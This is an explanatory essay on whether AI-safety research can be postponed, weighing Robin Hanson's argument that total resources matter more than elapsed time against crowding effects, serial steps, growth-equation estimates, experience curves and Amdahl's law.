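# Total resources or elapsed time: what solving a problem takes, and when research should be postponed

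## The claim and the argument for waiting

Research timing is the question of when to work on a problem that somebody must solve by some future date. Starting early leaves more years for the work, while waiting lets people use what they have learned and saved in the meantime. The better choice depends a good deal on whether a short, large effort can do the same job as a long, small one, which varies with the kind of work.

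The question became a point of dispute in AI safety, the research that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. In 2019 Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued for a late start in a comment on Wei Dai's *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* (2019), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. "Solving problems is mostly a matter of total resources devoted, not time devoted," he wrote. He allowed that some problems have "intrinsic clocks", but he did not think AI risk looked like one of them. If people can put large resources into the problem once signs of trouble appear, he found it tempting to save resources today for that later push, because people will know a lot more by then and saved resources grow.

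The exchange began with an August 2017 blog post in which Hanson argued that society at large had one main reason to worry about AI risk so early. He and others call this scenario foom: a single AI system improves so fast, and with so little warning, that within hours to months it is more powerful than the rest of the world combined. Law, competition, social norms and politics restrain ordinary firms and governments but could not restrain such a system, so safety would depend on its initial design. Hanson thought foom unlikely and concluded that current work on AI risk was worth much less than its supporters believed. Dai replied with four reasons for urgency that do not depend on foom, including that human property rights may not survive alongside far more capable machines. Hanson's comment shifted the discussion from whether AI is dangerous to when to act on the danger.

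In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview recorded in September 2019 by AI Impacts, a research group on the future of AI, Hanson said that AI would at some point deserve a fair amount of effort, but probably not yet. In the thread under Dai's post, he also wanted a few people working on the problem already, to keep track of it and tell everyone else if they saw it coming. He objected to calls for more than that. A *Linkpost* from June 2022 records that he still held this position that month, when he asked "Why Not Wait On AI Risk?"

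### Effort and time

An example separates the ideas that Hanson's sentence combines. A homeowner wants a hundred-metre drainage ditch dug before the first heavy storm of autumn. One labourer, digging two metres a day, would finish in fifty days. Fifty labourers, each digging a two-metre stretch, would finish in one day. The total effort, the sum of work over the whole project, is fifty person-days in both cases, but the elapsed time, the calendar time from start to finish, falls from fifty days to one. Digging is parallel work, which means people can divide it and do their shares at the same time.

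Suppose the owner also wants a row of trees to hold the slope. The trees take fifteen years to root deeply enough, and fifty gardeners cannot make them grow faster than one can. This built-in delay is what Hanson meant by intrinsic clocks.

Serial work falls between digging a ditch, which goes faster with more people, and growing a tree, which no one can speed up. Before anyone digs, someone has to find where the water runs, then choose a line for the ditch, then mark it out. Each step needs the result of the one before. A better surveyor may finish a step sooner, but a second surveyor cannot mark out the line while the first is still looking for the water. The longest chain of such steps in a project is its serial depth, which sets a minimum for the elapsed time however many people the owner hires.

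The storm is the deadline, and the owner does not know its date. A forecast three days ahead gives the owner three days of warning time. That is plenty for the ditch if fifty labourers are within reach, and an owner who kept the money in the bank all summer has lost nothing. The same warning is useless for the trees, so nobody can call a warning long or short without knowing the least time in which the work can be finished.

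### The argument in six premises

Hanson's comment takes only a few lines, but it contains six separate claims and a recommendation.

1. Success depends on total effort and hardly at all on elapsed time.
2. This problem has no built-in delay.
3. Recognisable signs of the problem will appear before the deadline.
4. People will be able to move large resources to it when the signs appear.
5. Resources that people save now will become more resources later.
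6. People will know more about the problem later.

Therefore people should save now and make a large push later.

This list makes the argument look more like a proof than Hanson intended. He wrote of a temptation to wait, and told AI Impacts that the reasons for waiting have to be weighed against any special advantage of acting early. The list is still useful because it separates whether a late push can work at all (claims 1 to 4) from whether it beats an early start (claims 5 and 6). If only claims 5 and 6 are false, the date of the work makes no difference, and a person who waited has lost little. But if claims 5 and 6 are true and one of the first four is false, that person may have more money and a better understanding by the deadline and still be unable to solve the problem in time.

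Hanson gave no formula, but a simple one shows where each premise enters. Let W be the warning time, M the time it takes to gather people and money once the warning comes, and E the shortest elapsed time in which those people can then finish. A late push succeeds only if

M + E ≤ W.

Let R be the total effort the problem requires, in researcher-years, and N the number of researchers in the push. If premises 1 and 2 hold exactly, E is R divided by N. Suppose a problem requires 1,000 researcher-years and recruitment takes two years. A push with 100 researchers lasts ten years and needs twelve years of warning, while a push with 1,000 researchers lasts one year and needs three years of warning. According to premise 5, waiting will make N larger, since a fund that has doubled can pay twice as many people at the same salaries. Waiting will also make R smaller, according to premise 6, because people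 who understand the problem waste less work on it.

### How each premise could fail

Hanson and his opponents argued longest over premise 3. If the storm comes without a forecast, the house floods, even though fifty labourers could have dug the ditch in a day. Premise 1 is true in that case, but waiting is still wrong because W is zero. The same is true of foom, and Hanson accepted what follows. He told AI Impacts that if AI arrives suddenly, in one place and beyond anyone's influence, people can act only beforehand, and if they cannot tell when it will arrive, they have to act now. He calculated that with an average wait of two centuries and the same chance of arrival every year, the chance for next year is half a percent, which he called "pretty high", enough to justify doing something. He thought this was the wrong picture of AI, since he expected progress to come mostly in small steps.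 His long dispute over foom with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who had once shared his blog, was therefore about warning and did not challenge the claim about total resources.

Waiting may be right even if events move fast, as one comment under Dai's post noted, provided that the warning is long enough and resources can reach the problem quickly enough. Another comment addressed a situation in which foom and gradual development are equally likely, and gradual development would bring ten times the funding once the evidence was in. Today's money should then go to the foom case, because more reluctant funders will pay for the gradual case when they see it. On this reasoning, some early work is right even if premise 3 is as likely true as false, so long as that work suits a world in which no warning comes.

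Premise 1 can be partly false. Hanson wrote "mostly", and if the premise is only slightly off, a late push would just cost more than the same work spread over many years. But it may be far off. Someone who replied to him compared AI alignment, the part of safety research that aims at systems that do what their makers intend, with the invention of general relativity, and said that fifty Einsteins would not have done it fifty times as fast. If that is right, extra spending stops reducing E long before the money runs out, and a warning that seems long enough is too short.

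Much of the disagreement about AI depends on this premise, even where it seems to be about something else. *Thoughts on Robin Hanson’s AI Impacts interview*, a reply on LessWrong, describes how waiting could end badly without foom. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a human's, develops over a decade or two. The accidents get worse each year, and every proposed repair either fails or makes the system less useful. Everyone sees the accidents, so premise 3 holds. The reply gives the standard argument behind this scenario, which is that if AGI takes N years and safety research takes N+5, the world is in a bad situation. This argument assumes that extra researchers cannot shorten safety research much. Hanson could answer that it takes N+5 years only at today's level of effort, and that ten times as many people would finish it in a fraction of the time. To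 settle this, both sides would have to look at how well the research can be divided among more people, which the accidents don't show.

Dai has the same kind of worry. In *The argument from philosophical difficulty* (Dai, 2019), he held that deciding how to direct humanity's future requires solving many philosophical problems beyond AI safety, and in his exchange with Hanson he said that these might take a century or more even if people began at once. If so, a clear ten-year warning would be nearly useless. Hanson doubted that philosophy would help much, and expected useful work to begin when people could see what the systems were like. He denied that the slow philosophical work was part of the problem, but did not show that a larger effort could speed it up.

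If premise 2 fails for only a few parts of a problem, the conclusion still holds for the rest, provided that somebody identifies those parts in time to start them. The owner with both projects can plant the trees this year and leave the ditch until the forecast. Similarly, if one part of a research problem has a built-in delay, such as a trial that must follow its subjects for two years, people can begin that part early and postpone everything else. Hanson's only support for premise 2 was his impression that AI risk is not a problem of this kind.

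On premise 4, money alone is not enough for a late push. If every house on the hill calls the same fifty labourers on the morning of the forecast, there may be too few to go round. Research needs trained people, and M, the time it takes to gather them, may be longer than the warning. When AI Impacts asked Hanson about field-building, the effort to attract and train researchers before their work becomes urgent, he said that people should build a field only just before they want to use it, and that starting earlier by a factor of ten would be crazy. This rule also implies a latest start date. Suppose that a field takes fifteen years to build, that the main research then takes two, and that the warning will come five years before the deadline. People must start building at least seventeen years before the deadline, which is twelve years before the warning, but they can still leave the main research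 until after it. Hanson's reason not to build in 2019 was that he thought human-level AI was at least a century away. A reader who expects it much sooner can accept his rule and reach the opposite conclusion.

If a late push can work, either premise 5 or premise 6 is enough to justify waiting. Premise 5 is plausible for money and much less so for talent, since, as Dai observed, leaving a researcher idle today does not create more researchers later. For premise 6 Hanson relied on historical comparison. He asked his interviewers to imagine giving people in the year 1000 the task of dealing with nuclear war or social media addiction. In a later passage, which *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes, he used the year 1500 and the control of twentieth-century organisations and weapons. People at those dates could have done almost nothing useful, but they were also centuries away from the problem, so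 the comparison should persuade only someone who already believes that AI is similarly distant. Dai added the more important qualification that the case for waiting depends on how much tools and understanding will improve without anyone working specifically to improve them. Safety researchers who wait will gain the knowledge that ordinary AI development produces as a by-product, but waiting leaves R unchanged for the part of the problem that requires knowledge only safety research can produce.

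The argument also assumes that the problem does not grow while people wait, which Hanson's comment leaves out. If a neighbour pours a concrete drive across the line of the ditch in August, the owner who waits until October has to break concrete, even if all six premises are true. Hanson knew of this possibility. In the interview he named "an especially early choice point" among the things that could outweigh the case for waiting, and said that he had not heard a convincing example apart from foom. *Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview*, a reply on LessWrong, offers one. It argues that today's AI research determines what kind of AGI people will build, and that it is far easier to persuade the world to abandon a dangerous design while it is decades from completion than after somebody has published working code.

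In the thread under Hanson's post, Dai pointed out that a person can accept everything Hanson has said so far and still disagree with him about the date. Once people agree that the problem will deserve work some day, he argued, the starting date depends on judgements about how hard the problem is, which sign leaves enough time, how far tools will improve by themselves and what savings will buy. Somebody could judge that the sign has already come. Hanson answered that AGI was not remotely close and that he did not believe people who thought they saw signs of it. He added that most researchers call for more money for their own area, so outsiders should hold such calls to a higher standard. Dai replied that he took no pay for the work, apart from some informal prizes, and asked what outsiders should do if they lack the knowledge to judge the arguments themselves.

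## When total effort is all that matters

Doubling the number of researchers in a field rarely doubles its results. People who doubt that a late push can work often point to this, as someone did in reply to Hanson's comment. But there are two possible reasons for it, and only the second means that hurrying wastes effort. Later discoveries may be harder, because people make the easy ones first. Or researchers who work at the same time may get in each other's way, by repeating each other's experiments, missing each other's results or competing for the same equipment.

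Suppose the ground under the drainage ditch gets harder with depth, so that the whole ditch takes a hundred person-days instead of fifty. One labourer then needs a hundred days and fifty labourers need two, so the hard ground doubles the work however fast the ditch is dug. Now suppose the ground is soft, but the site is so cramped that fifty people get in each other's way and each digs at half speed. One labourer still finishes in fifty days, but fifty labourers take two days, which is a hundred person-days of work. The cramped site adds work only when the owner wants the ditch dug quickly.

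Hanson's premise that only total effort matters conflicts with crowding. It is compatible with each discovery being harder than the last, because that makes progress harder for everyone in the field, whether they work early or late.

### The growth equation

Economists have a standard equation that keeps the two effects apart. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, introduced it to repair a fault in earlier models, which implied that a country with twice as many researchers would see its technology improve at twice the rate. The records of industrial countries showed nothing of the kind. With N for the number of researchers, his replacement is

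(dA/dt)/A = θ · N^λ · A^(−β).

A is the level of technology, or of whatever else the researchers are trying to improve, and the left side is its growth rate. The constant θ sets how productive research is in general. The crowding exponent λ determines how the growth rate responds to the number of people working at once. Doubling that number doubles the growth rate at λ = 1, raises it by 68% at λ = 0.75 and by 41% at λ = 0.5, and has no effect at λ = 0. The exponent β determines how much harder progress becomes as technology advances. If the number of researchers stays constant, each doubling of A halves the growth rate at β = 1 and cuts it to an eighth at β = 3.

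For a project with a deadline, the useful step is to move every A to one side and add up from start to finish. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of ways to measure these exponents, give the result:

(A_end^β − A_start^β) / β = θ · ∫ N^λ dt.

The left side depends only on where the project starts, where it has to end and how fast the work gets harder. The integral on the right adds up N^λ over time, and any schedule that makes it equal to the left side will finish the project. At λ = 1 the integral is the number of researcher-years, or total effort, so it makes no difference whether that effort is spread over one year or thirty, however large β is.

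A team of ten working for ten years and a team of a hundred working for one year both put in 100 researcher-years. If a team's work each year equals its size raised to the power λ, both teams do 100 units of work at λ = 1. At λ = 0.75, the small team does 10 × 10^0.75, or about 56, and the large team does 100^0.75, or about 32. At λ = 0.5, the totals are about 32 and 10, so the large team does less than a third of the work for the same wages.

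Changing β has no such effect. If A starts at 1, θ is 0.01 and λ stays at 1, both teams raise A to 2.7 when β is 0, but only to 1.6 when β is 3. The higher β makes discoveries harder and cuts each team's progress by about two thirds, but it puts neither team ahead.

### The cost of finishing sooner

The same equation gives the price of a shorter schedule. Suppose that N researchers would finish in T years, and their sponsor wants the result k times sooner, in T/k years. A larger team, N′, has to reach the same sum in the shorter time:

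N′^λ · (T/k) = N^λ · T, and so N′ = k^(1/λ) · N.

The larger team works for only T/k years, so its total effort is k^(1/λ) divided by k times the original. Total effort therefore rises by a factor of

k^(1/λ − 1).

| λ | Total effort to finish 2 times sooner | Total effort to finish 10 times sooner | Team needed to finish 10 times sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unchanged | unchanged | 10 times as large |
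| 0.75 | 1.3 times | 2.2 times | 22 times as large |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 10 times | 100 times as large |
| 0.4 | 2.8 times | 32 times | 316 times as large |
| 0.25 | 8 times | 1,000 times | 10,000 times as large |

A λ of 0.75 barely weakens the case for waiting. A fund that has slightly more than doubled by the time the warning comes could pay for cutting the schedule to a tenth. At 0.5 the fund would have to grow tenfold, and at 0.25 no plausible amount of saving would be enough. How much the case weakens also depends on how much time the sponsor wants to cut. Even at λ = 0.25, halving the schedule costs only eight times as much, which a frightened government might well pay.

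Crowding also increases the warning a push needs. The earlier example, in which 1,000 researchers replaced 100 after two years of recruitment, required three years of warning with λ = 1. At λ = 0.75 the same push lasts 1.8 years and needs 3.8 years of warning, and at λ = 0.5 it lasts 3.2 years and needs 5.2. Ten years of warning is enough in all three cases, but four years is too short if λ is 0.5.

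The formula makes two assumptions that may not hold for real projects. It assumes that adding people always speeds up the work, although serial steps would limit the useful size of a team. It also assumes that λ, the crowding exponent, is constant. One person who replied to Hanson guessed, based on software development, that output grows with the logarithm of the number of programmers. If so, λ falls from 0.43 with ten programmers to 0.22 with a hundred, and each further cut in elapsed time takes more extra effort than the last.

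According to the same reply, λ should be close to 1 when a solution takes one breakthrough that a small team could make, and many small teams look for it independently. Each team has its own chance of success every year, so ten times as many teams find it, on average, in a tenth of the time and for the same total effort. The reply gave public-key encryption as an example of such a breakthrough and the Moon landing as a project of the other sort, and suggested that AI safety might resemble the encryption case. The speedup comes without extra total effort only if the teams search independently. If ten teams read the same papers and try the same promising idea first, nine of them are duplicating work.

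### A thousand times as many scientists

Another person in the thread objected to Hanson's argument, pointing out that a thousandfold increase in the resources of various scientific fields had not produced a thousandfold speed-up. The objector suggested three possible reasons: the easy discoveries were gone, only a few exceptionally able people mattered, or coordination became harder as fields grew. The first is an effect of β, while the other two would lower λ if N is the number of researchers. The objector conceded that Hanson's argument could stand if the first reason was the full explanation.

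β alone could explain why a thousandfold increase in scientists brings no speed-up, provided that the field has advanced far enough in the meantime. Suppose that there is no crowding, so λ = 1, and that β is 3.1, a published estimate for the American economy. The equation then predicts that a thousand times as many researchers will produce exactly the old growth rate once A^3.1 has risen a thousandfold, which happens when technology has become about nine times better. That is not a great deal of progress over a century or two.

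Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, assembled the best-known evidence of this pattern. They defined research productivity as the growth rate of an industry or economy divided by its effective number of researchers. In the United States, the number of researchers had risen by a factor of 23 since the 1930s, while the growth rate of productivity had fallen by a little less than half, so research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. They found similar declines in research productivity for corn, soybean and wheat yields, and for most measures of progress against cancer and heart disease. In the published version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) report that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

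The chip industry also shows why a fall in research productivity is a poor guide to β: the fall depends on how much the technology has improved, as well as on how quickly further improvement gets harder. Growth per researcher fell by a factor of 18 in the industry, but chips became roughly three million times denser over the same years. Because the increase in difficulty was small relative to that improvement, Bloom and colleagues obtain a β of only 0.2, compared with 3.4 for the whole economy in the working paper and as much as 7.2 for corn.

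All these values of β assume that λ is 1. Taken literally, that assumption implies that someone who hired all the chip researchers of 1971 to 2014 for the single year 1971 would have had the chips of 2014 by the end of that year. Hardly anyone would believe this, since engineers designed each generation of chips on computers that contained the previous one. So λ cannot be 1 when research is compressed that much, though it may be when research is compressed less.

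The pattern can also be explained without β. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas*, a forum post, disputes the view that the return on research is falling because of the ideas themselves. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of economic models, describe an alternative in which β and λ are both effectively zero. Discoveries get no harder, but extra researchers add almost nothing, perhaps because experiments have to be done in sequence. A growing number of scientists would then produce constant growth, as it has. If this reading is correct, the objector is right and a late push is hopeless, whereas a late push takes no extra total effort if Bloom and colleagues are correct. The slow return on a thousandfold increase supports both readings equally well.

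Part of what looks like β may also make elapsed time matter. Bloom and colleagues cite earlier work which found that inventors were getting their first patents at a later age and working in larger teams, apparently because they had more to learn before they could contribute. Longer training increases the effort each discovery takes, as β would. But it also means that new recruits can't contribute for some years, and hiring more of them doesn't make any of them learn faster.

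### Where the published values of λ come from

To see why it is so hard to measure λ, suppose that the number of researchers grows at a steady rate g_N and technology at a steady rate g_A. Since the left side of the growth equation is then constant, the right side must be too, and that requires

λ · g_N = β · g_A.

Any pair of exponents with the right ratio fits such a history perfectly. From 1948 to 2014, American productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research input by 5.15%, according to figures that Erdil and colleagues took from Bloom and colleagues. The ratio λ/β is therefore about 0.27, which fits a λ of 1 with a β of 3.7, 0.5 with 1.8, or 0.1 with 0.37. But these pairs imply different amounts of total effort to do the same research in a tenth of the time. The total would stay the same with the first pair, rise tenfold with the second and rise a billionfold with the third.

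This was not a problem for economists studying long-run growth, which depends on the ratio. Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 for several reasons. They measured research as spending divided by the wages of educated workers, so a less able researcher on a lower salary already counted for less. A different λ would change how fast research productivity fell but not whether it fell. They also knew of no agreed value, and noted that one earlier author had considered a λ above 1, since researchers may help each other more than they get in each other's way. When they repeated the calculations with λ at 0.75 as a check, the decline for the whole economy slowed from 5.3% a year to 4.1%, and nearly all the other declines also became smaller without disappearing.

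Another of their reasons was that they expected λ to differ between the short run and the long run. Duplication and a shortage of talent could well take effect if someone tried to double the amount of research within a year, they wrote, but less so if research grew gradually. Waiting and then pushing late would mean trying to far more than double research within a few years. Even a sound estimate of λ from decades of gradual growth would therefore overstate what a late push could achieve.

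*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion (2025)* uses the 0.75 from this check, which it attributes to an assumption by Bloom and colleagues, to calculate how much technological progress AI researchers might produce. It concludes that a decade of rapidly growing research effort could be worth more than 300 years of progress at the ordinary rate. That result depends partly on the 0.75 exponent, which nobody measured.

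*GATE (2025)*, a model of the economic effects of AI automation, treats research on AI software in a similar way. The most reliable evidence concerns the ratio of the two exponents, which an earlier study put at about 1.25 for software. The model therefore sets λ to 0.4 and works out the other exponent from the ratio, though a neighbouring calculation uses 0.14 for λ. The discrepancy doesn't matter if only the ratio is of interest, but finishing ten times sooner takes 32 times as much total effort if λ is 0.4 and more than a million times as much if it is 0.14.

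#### Attempts to measure it

Erdil and colleagues tried to estimate λ and β separately for the American economy, using a version of the growth equation that allows for random variation from year to year. Their best estimate of λ was 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82, so reasonable values range from extra researchers having no effect to large teams being more efficient than small ones. The estimate is this imprecise because research input and productivity rose together so steadily, with a correlation of 0.974, that 67 years of data carry about as much information about the separate exponents as three independent years would. Erdil and colleagues could not even rule out, at the usual standard of significance, that their measure of research had no influence on productivity.

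They had more success with Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers test proposed changes on a shared network of computers and keep public records of the tests and the program's playing strength. Erdil and colleagues measured progress by the computation the program needs to play at a given level, and effort by the number of tests completed per day. The number of tests rose and fell considerably between 2013 and 2024 while the program kept improving, so they could estimate the two exponents separately. They put λ at 0.39, with a standard error of 0.08, and β at 0.48. With that λ, twice the speed would take about three times the total effort, and ten times the speed about 36 times.

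This is the best direct estimate among their cases, but it still needs careful interpretation. It measures the effect of running more tests, not of enlarging the whole project. If the number of programmers with good ideas stays the same, extra tests will go to poorer ideas, and λ will look lower than it would if programmers and tests increased together. The causation may also run the other way, since volunteers may offer more computer time when the program is improving quickly. The authors looked for an outside event that had changed the amount of testing without otherwise affecting progress, but found none they could use.

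For each of four other areas of software, they had only one figure for overall progress. Their central estimates of λ were 1.26 for linear programming, 1.41 for computer vision, 1.48 for reinforcement learning and 2.14 for programs that solve logical constraints. These estimates suggest that a late push could work, but the ranges around them are wide, running from 0.29 to 6.02 for computer vision. They had started with a deliberately vague assumption whose midpoint was 1, and a single observation could not move the estimates far from it.

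Older studies, many of which measured output by patents, mostly found lower values. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D (2022)* collects a number of them, and their estimated exponents on research input run from 0.10 to 0.85, with most below 0.5. Sequeira and Neves (2020) combined many such estimates in a meta-analysis, *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*. Erdil and colleagues summarise it as showing fairly strong diminishing returns to added inputs. Patents are a doubtful measure because their number depends on patent law as well as on discovery. If legal changes move the count while research stays the same, or research changes while the count does not, the estimate of λ will be too low.

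Estimates of λ also depend on what a study counts as N. If a field hires its best people first, doubling the headcount less than doubles the talent, so λ per head is below 1 even if researchers don't hinder one another. Ekerdt and Wu's attempt to remove this effect, reported by Trammell and Korinek, raises the ratio λ/β for the American economy from about 1/3 to about 3/5. Counting money instead of people solves the problem only as long as salaries don't change. When spending rises suddenly, many employers compete for the same few specialists, and part of the extra money goes to raising their pay.

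Estimates for AI research have all these difficulties, and when AI systems do part of the research, it is also unclear what to count as N. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that the ratio λ/β is above 1 for AI software, but that ratio reflects how fast progress has been relative to the growth in researchers, and doesn't determine λ. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement (2026)* calls the response of effective research effort to AI capability the hardest of its three terms to measure, and judges that the science of AI capabilities is in its infancy. Nobody has published a comparable estimate for AI safety research, which has no agreed measure of A.

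The evidence doesn't support a λ of exactly 1, but there is a fair amount of support for a lower value. Since Hanson wrote "mostly", a value of 0.75 would fit his claim well enough. At 0.4, it would still be possible to halve the time with about three times the total effort, but anyone who followhis advice by leaving nearly all the work to the end would need far more effort in total.

### Why history rarely separates effort from time

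The same difficulty goes back further in the study of manufacturing. In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, reported that aeroplanes became cheaper by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number built doubled. In the general form of Wright's law, cost depends on cumulative production. In the general form of Moore's law, which began as an observation about computer chips, the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage every year. People can lower the cost quickly by building a lot at once if Wright's law describes the true cause, but they have to wait if Moore's law does.

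Let Q be cumulative production. Under Wright's law, cost is proportional to Q^(−w), and under Moore's law it is proportional to e^(−mt), where t is time. If Q grows exponentially, as e^(gt), Wright's law makes cost proportional to e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law with m = wg. For example, if cost falls by 20% with each doubling of Q, and Q doubles every three years, cost falls by about 7% a year. A forecast based only on time will then be exactly as accurate as one based on cumulative production.

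The two laws are in fact special cases of the growth equation. Let A be the inverse of cost, so that Wright's law becomes A = Q^w, leaving out constants. The growth rate of A is then w times the growth rate of Q, which is w times annual production q divided by Q. Since Q equals A^(1/w), the result is

(dA/dt)/A = w · q · A^(−1/w).

Wright's law is the growth equation with production in place of researchers, λ = 1 and β = 1/w. For a product that becomes 20% cheaper with each doubling of cumulative production, β is about 3.1. Moore's law is the same equation with λ = 0 and β = 0. The two laws therefore differ in the same way as the two readings of American research, one in which progress depends entirely on total effort and one in which extra effort has no effect. In both cases, steady exponential growth hides the difference.

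The two laws' predictions differ noticeably only when production departs from its steady growth, which is uncommon. If a government ordered so many units that Q doubled three times in one year, Wright's law would predict that the price of the product above would fall by nearly half, while Moore's law would predict the usual 7% fall.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared the laws using cost and production records for 62 technologies. They fitted several formulas to the data up to various earlier years and checked the forecasts against what happened later. Wright's law forecast best, but Moore's law was almost as accurate because production of most of these technologies had grown roughly exponentially, which made the two formulas' predictions nearly the same. In *How Well Do Experience Curves Predict Technological Progress?*,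 Lafond and colleagues (2018) developed a method for estimating the likely errors of such forecasts and tested it on 51 products. Their analysis explains why forecasts based on cumulative production often differ little from those that extend the annual trend.

Even a good forecast would not have shown whether high production lowers cost. People buy more of a product when it becomes cheaper, so high production may be a result of low cost as well as a cause. Research has the same problem, since a field that is making progress attracts money and students.

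Production during the Second World War offers a way around both difficulties. Governments ordered aircraft, ships and weapons because they needed them, with little regard to whether prices had fallen, and production rose and fell too abruptly to follow a steady exponential. In *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022) used American wartime records to separate the effect of accumulated experience from that of passing time, and found that each accounted for roughly half of the fall in costs. The half associated with time need not mean that waiting itself lowered costs, because it includes improvements that reached the factories from elsewhere. Assembling the thousandth bomber is also a different task from discovering something new. But the wartime records show what happened when effort was compressed into less time, which data on American research since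 1948 cannot show because that research grew steadily.

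## Steps that must follow one another

Crowding makes a fast project expensive, but enough money can always overcome it. With λ at 0.5, getting a result a hundred times sooner takes a team ten thousand times as large, which the growth equation allows. Serial steps, however, set a minimum time, since ten steps that take a year each will take ten years however many scientists join the project.

### The shortest possible schedule

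Planners can work out a project's serial depth, D, from a list of its tasks, how long each one takes, and which other results it requires. They add up the times along every chain of dependent tasks, and the longest total is D. For the drainage ditch, suppose finding the water takes three days, choosing a line takes one, marking it out takes one, and each labourer needs a day to dig a two-metre stretch. D is then six days. The fifty stretches add only one day, because the labourers dig them at the same time.

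A built-in delay counts towards D like any other step, so a two-year trial adds two years to every chain of steps that includes it. Better tools can shorten an ordinary step, but doctors can avoid those two years only by accepting other evidence, such as a blood test that predicts survival.

Let R again be the total effort and N the number of researchers, and leave crowding aside. The elapsed time E cannot be less than R/N, and it cannot be less than D. In the 1960s the mathematician Ronald Graham proved that it need not be much more. If nobody sits idle while a task is ready to start, then

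E ≤ D + (R − D)/N,

which is never more than twice the larger of R/N and D.

In the earlier example, 1,000 researchers did 1,000 researcher-years of work in one year and needed three years of warning, two of them for recruitment. If that work includes a chain of steps that must be done in order and take ten years in total, the same researchers need between ten and eleven years to finish, and at least twelve years of warning. Hiring 10,000 researchers instead would save less than a year.

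Unlike crowding, a long chain wastes no effort if people join only when there is something for them to do, so the total stays at R. A larger fund therefore does not help. Hanson's fifth premise, that saved resources grow, can offset a λ below 1, but no return on investment shortens the ten-year chain.

It is often hard to tell whether a chain of steps is necessary. A clerk who adds up 1,000 numbers by keeping a running total performs 999 additions in a row. Five hundred clerks can add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and finish after ten rounds. They still perform 999 additions in total, but the serial depth falls from 999 steps to ten. Other problems seem to allow no such method. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that some problems are fundamentally sequential, so extra parallel processors cannot replace a long series of dependent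 steps. Most computer scientists believe that such problems exist, though nobody has proved it.

Research planners rarely have a full list of tasks before the work is done. Even afterwards, the historical record shows only the order in which discoveries came, and some of them might have come in another order or at the same time.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, used the cost of serial steps to argue against building computers out of many processors. Suppose that a share s of a job consists of serial steps and that N workers divide the rest perfectly. Compared with one worker, they speed up the job by a factor of

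1/(s + (1 − s)/N).

As N grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/s. If a tenth of the work is serial, the limit is tenfold.

| Researchers | Speed-up if a tenth of the work is serial | Speed-up with crowding, λ = 0.75 | Speed-up with crowding, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 32 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 178 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 32,000 | 1,000 |

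With ten researchers, a project that is one-tenth serial runs at almost the same speed as one with mild crowding. With a thousand, the partly serial project has nearly reached its maximum speed, while the crowded one is still getting faster. An economist who estimated λ for the partly serial project by adding a person or two to a very small team would get about 0.9. The same estimate would be 0.5 for a team of nine and 0.1 for a team of 81. A high λ measured while a field is small can therefore be a poor guide to how much a thousand people would speed up the work.

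Amdahl's formula is pessimistic in assuming that everyone else waits during the serial steps. It is the same as Graham's upper limit when s equals D/R. If the others can work on separate tasks in the meantime, the project finishes sooner, though never in less than D.

Several writers have applied Amdahl's formula to research done with AI. Duraisamy's *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025) gives the example of an AI system that does 40% of the work ninety times faster, which makes the whole job only about 65% faster. An infinitely fast system would make it 67% faster. In Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the gain in any field depends on the share of tasks that AI performs, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a model in which the share of tasks that AI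 can perform rises as the technology improves but never reaches 100%, so research capacity stays finite even with unlimited computing power. By Amdahl's formula, raising that share from 90% to 99% would raise the maximum speedup from tenfold to a hundredfold.

In these applications, though, the slow share is work that AI cannot do or speed up. People may be able to do some of it in parallel, in which case a sponsor can get round the limit by hiring more of them. Spending more on AI or on people fails to save time only for the part that must also be done in sequence.

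### Fifty teams looking for one answer

At the other extreme is the independent search for a single breakthrough. If each team has a probability p of success in any year, N teams working for T years succeed with probability

1 − (1 − p)^(NT).

Hanson's first premise is exactly true in this case, because the chance of success depends only on total effort in team-years, the number of teams (N) times the number of years (T). If each team has a 2% chance of success per year, fifty teams have a 64% chance in one year, and one team has the same chance over fifty years.

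A team has a 2% chance of success in a year if there are fifty possible approaches, only one works, and testing one takes a year. Fifty teams that choose independently and at random will test about 32 different approaches and have a 64% chance of including the right one. If they all follow fashion and test only the same ten approaches, their chance falls to 20%. A coordinator who gives each team a different approach raises it to 100%. A single team also reaches 100% in fifty years if it keeps track of which approaches have failed, but only 64% if it forgets them and chooses at random each year. So fifty teams working for one year can match one team working for fifty, but only if someone keeps them from testing the same approaches.

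Shared errors do more damage, because a coordinator may make them too. Suppose there is a 50% chance that everyone in the field holds a mistaken belief that makes success impossible, and that it takes ten years to discover the mistake. The one-year push then has a 32% chance of success, while the single team has about a 60% chance, because it would still have forty useful years after the mistake was discovered.

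In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Copies of a current AI model have highly correlated biases, which he considers a severe weakness in them as researchers, though he expects developers to be able to make them more varied than human teams.

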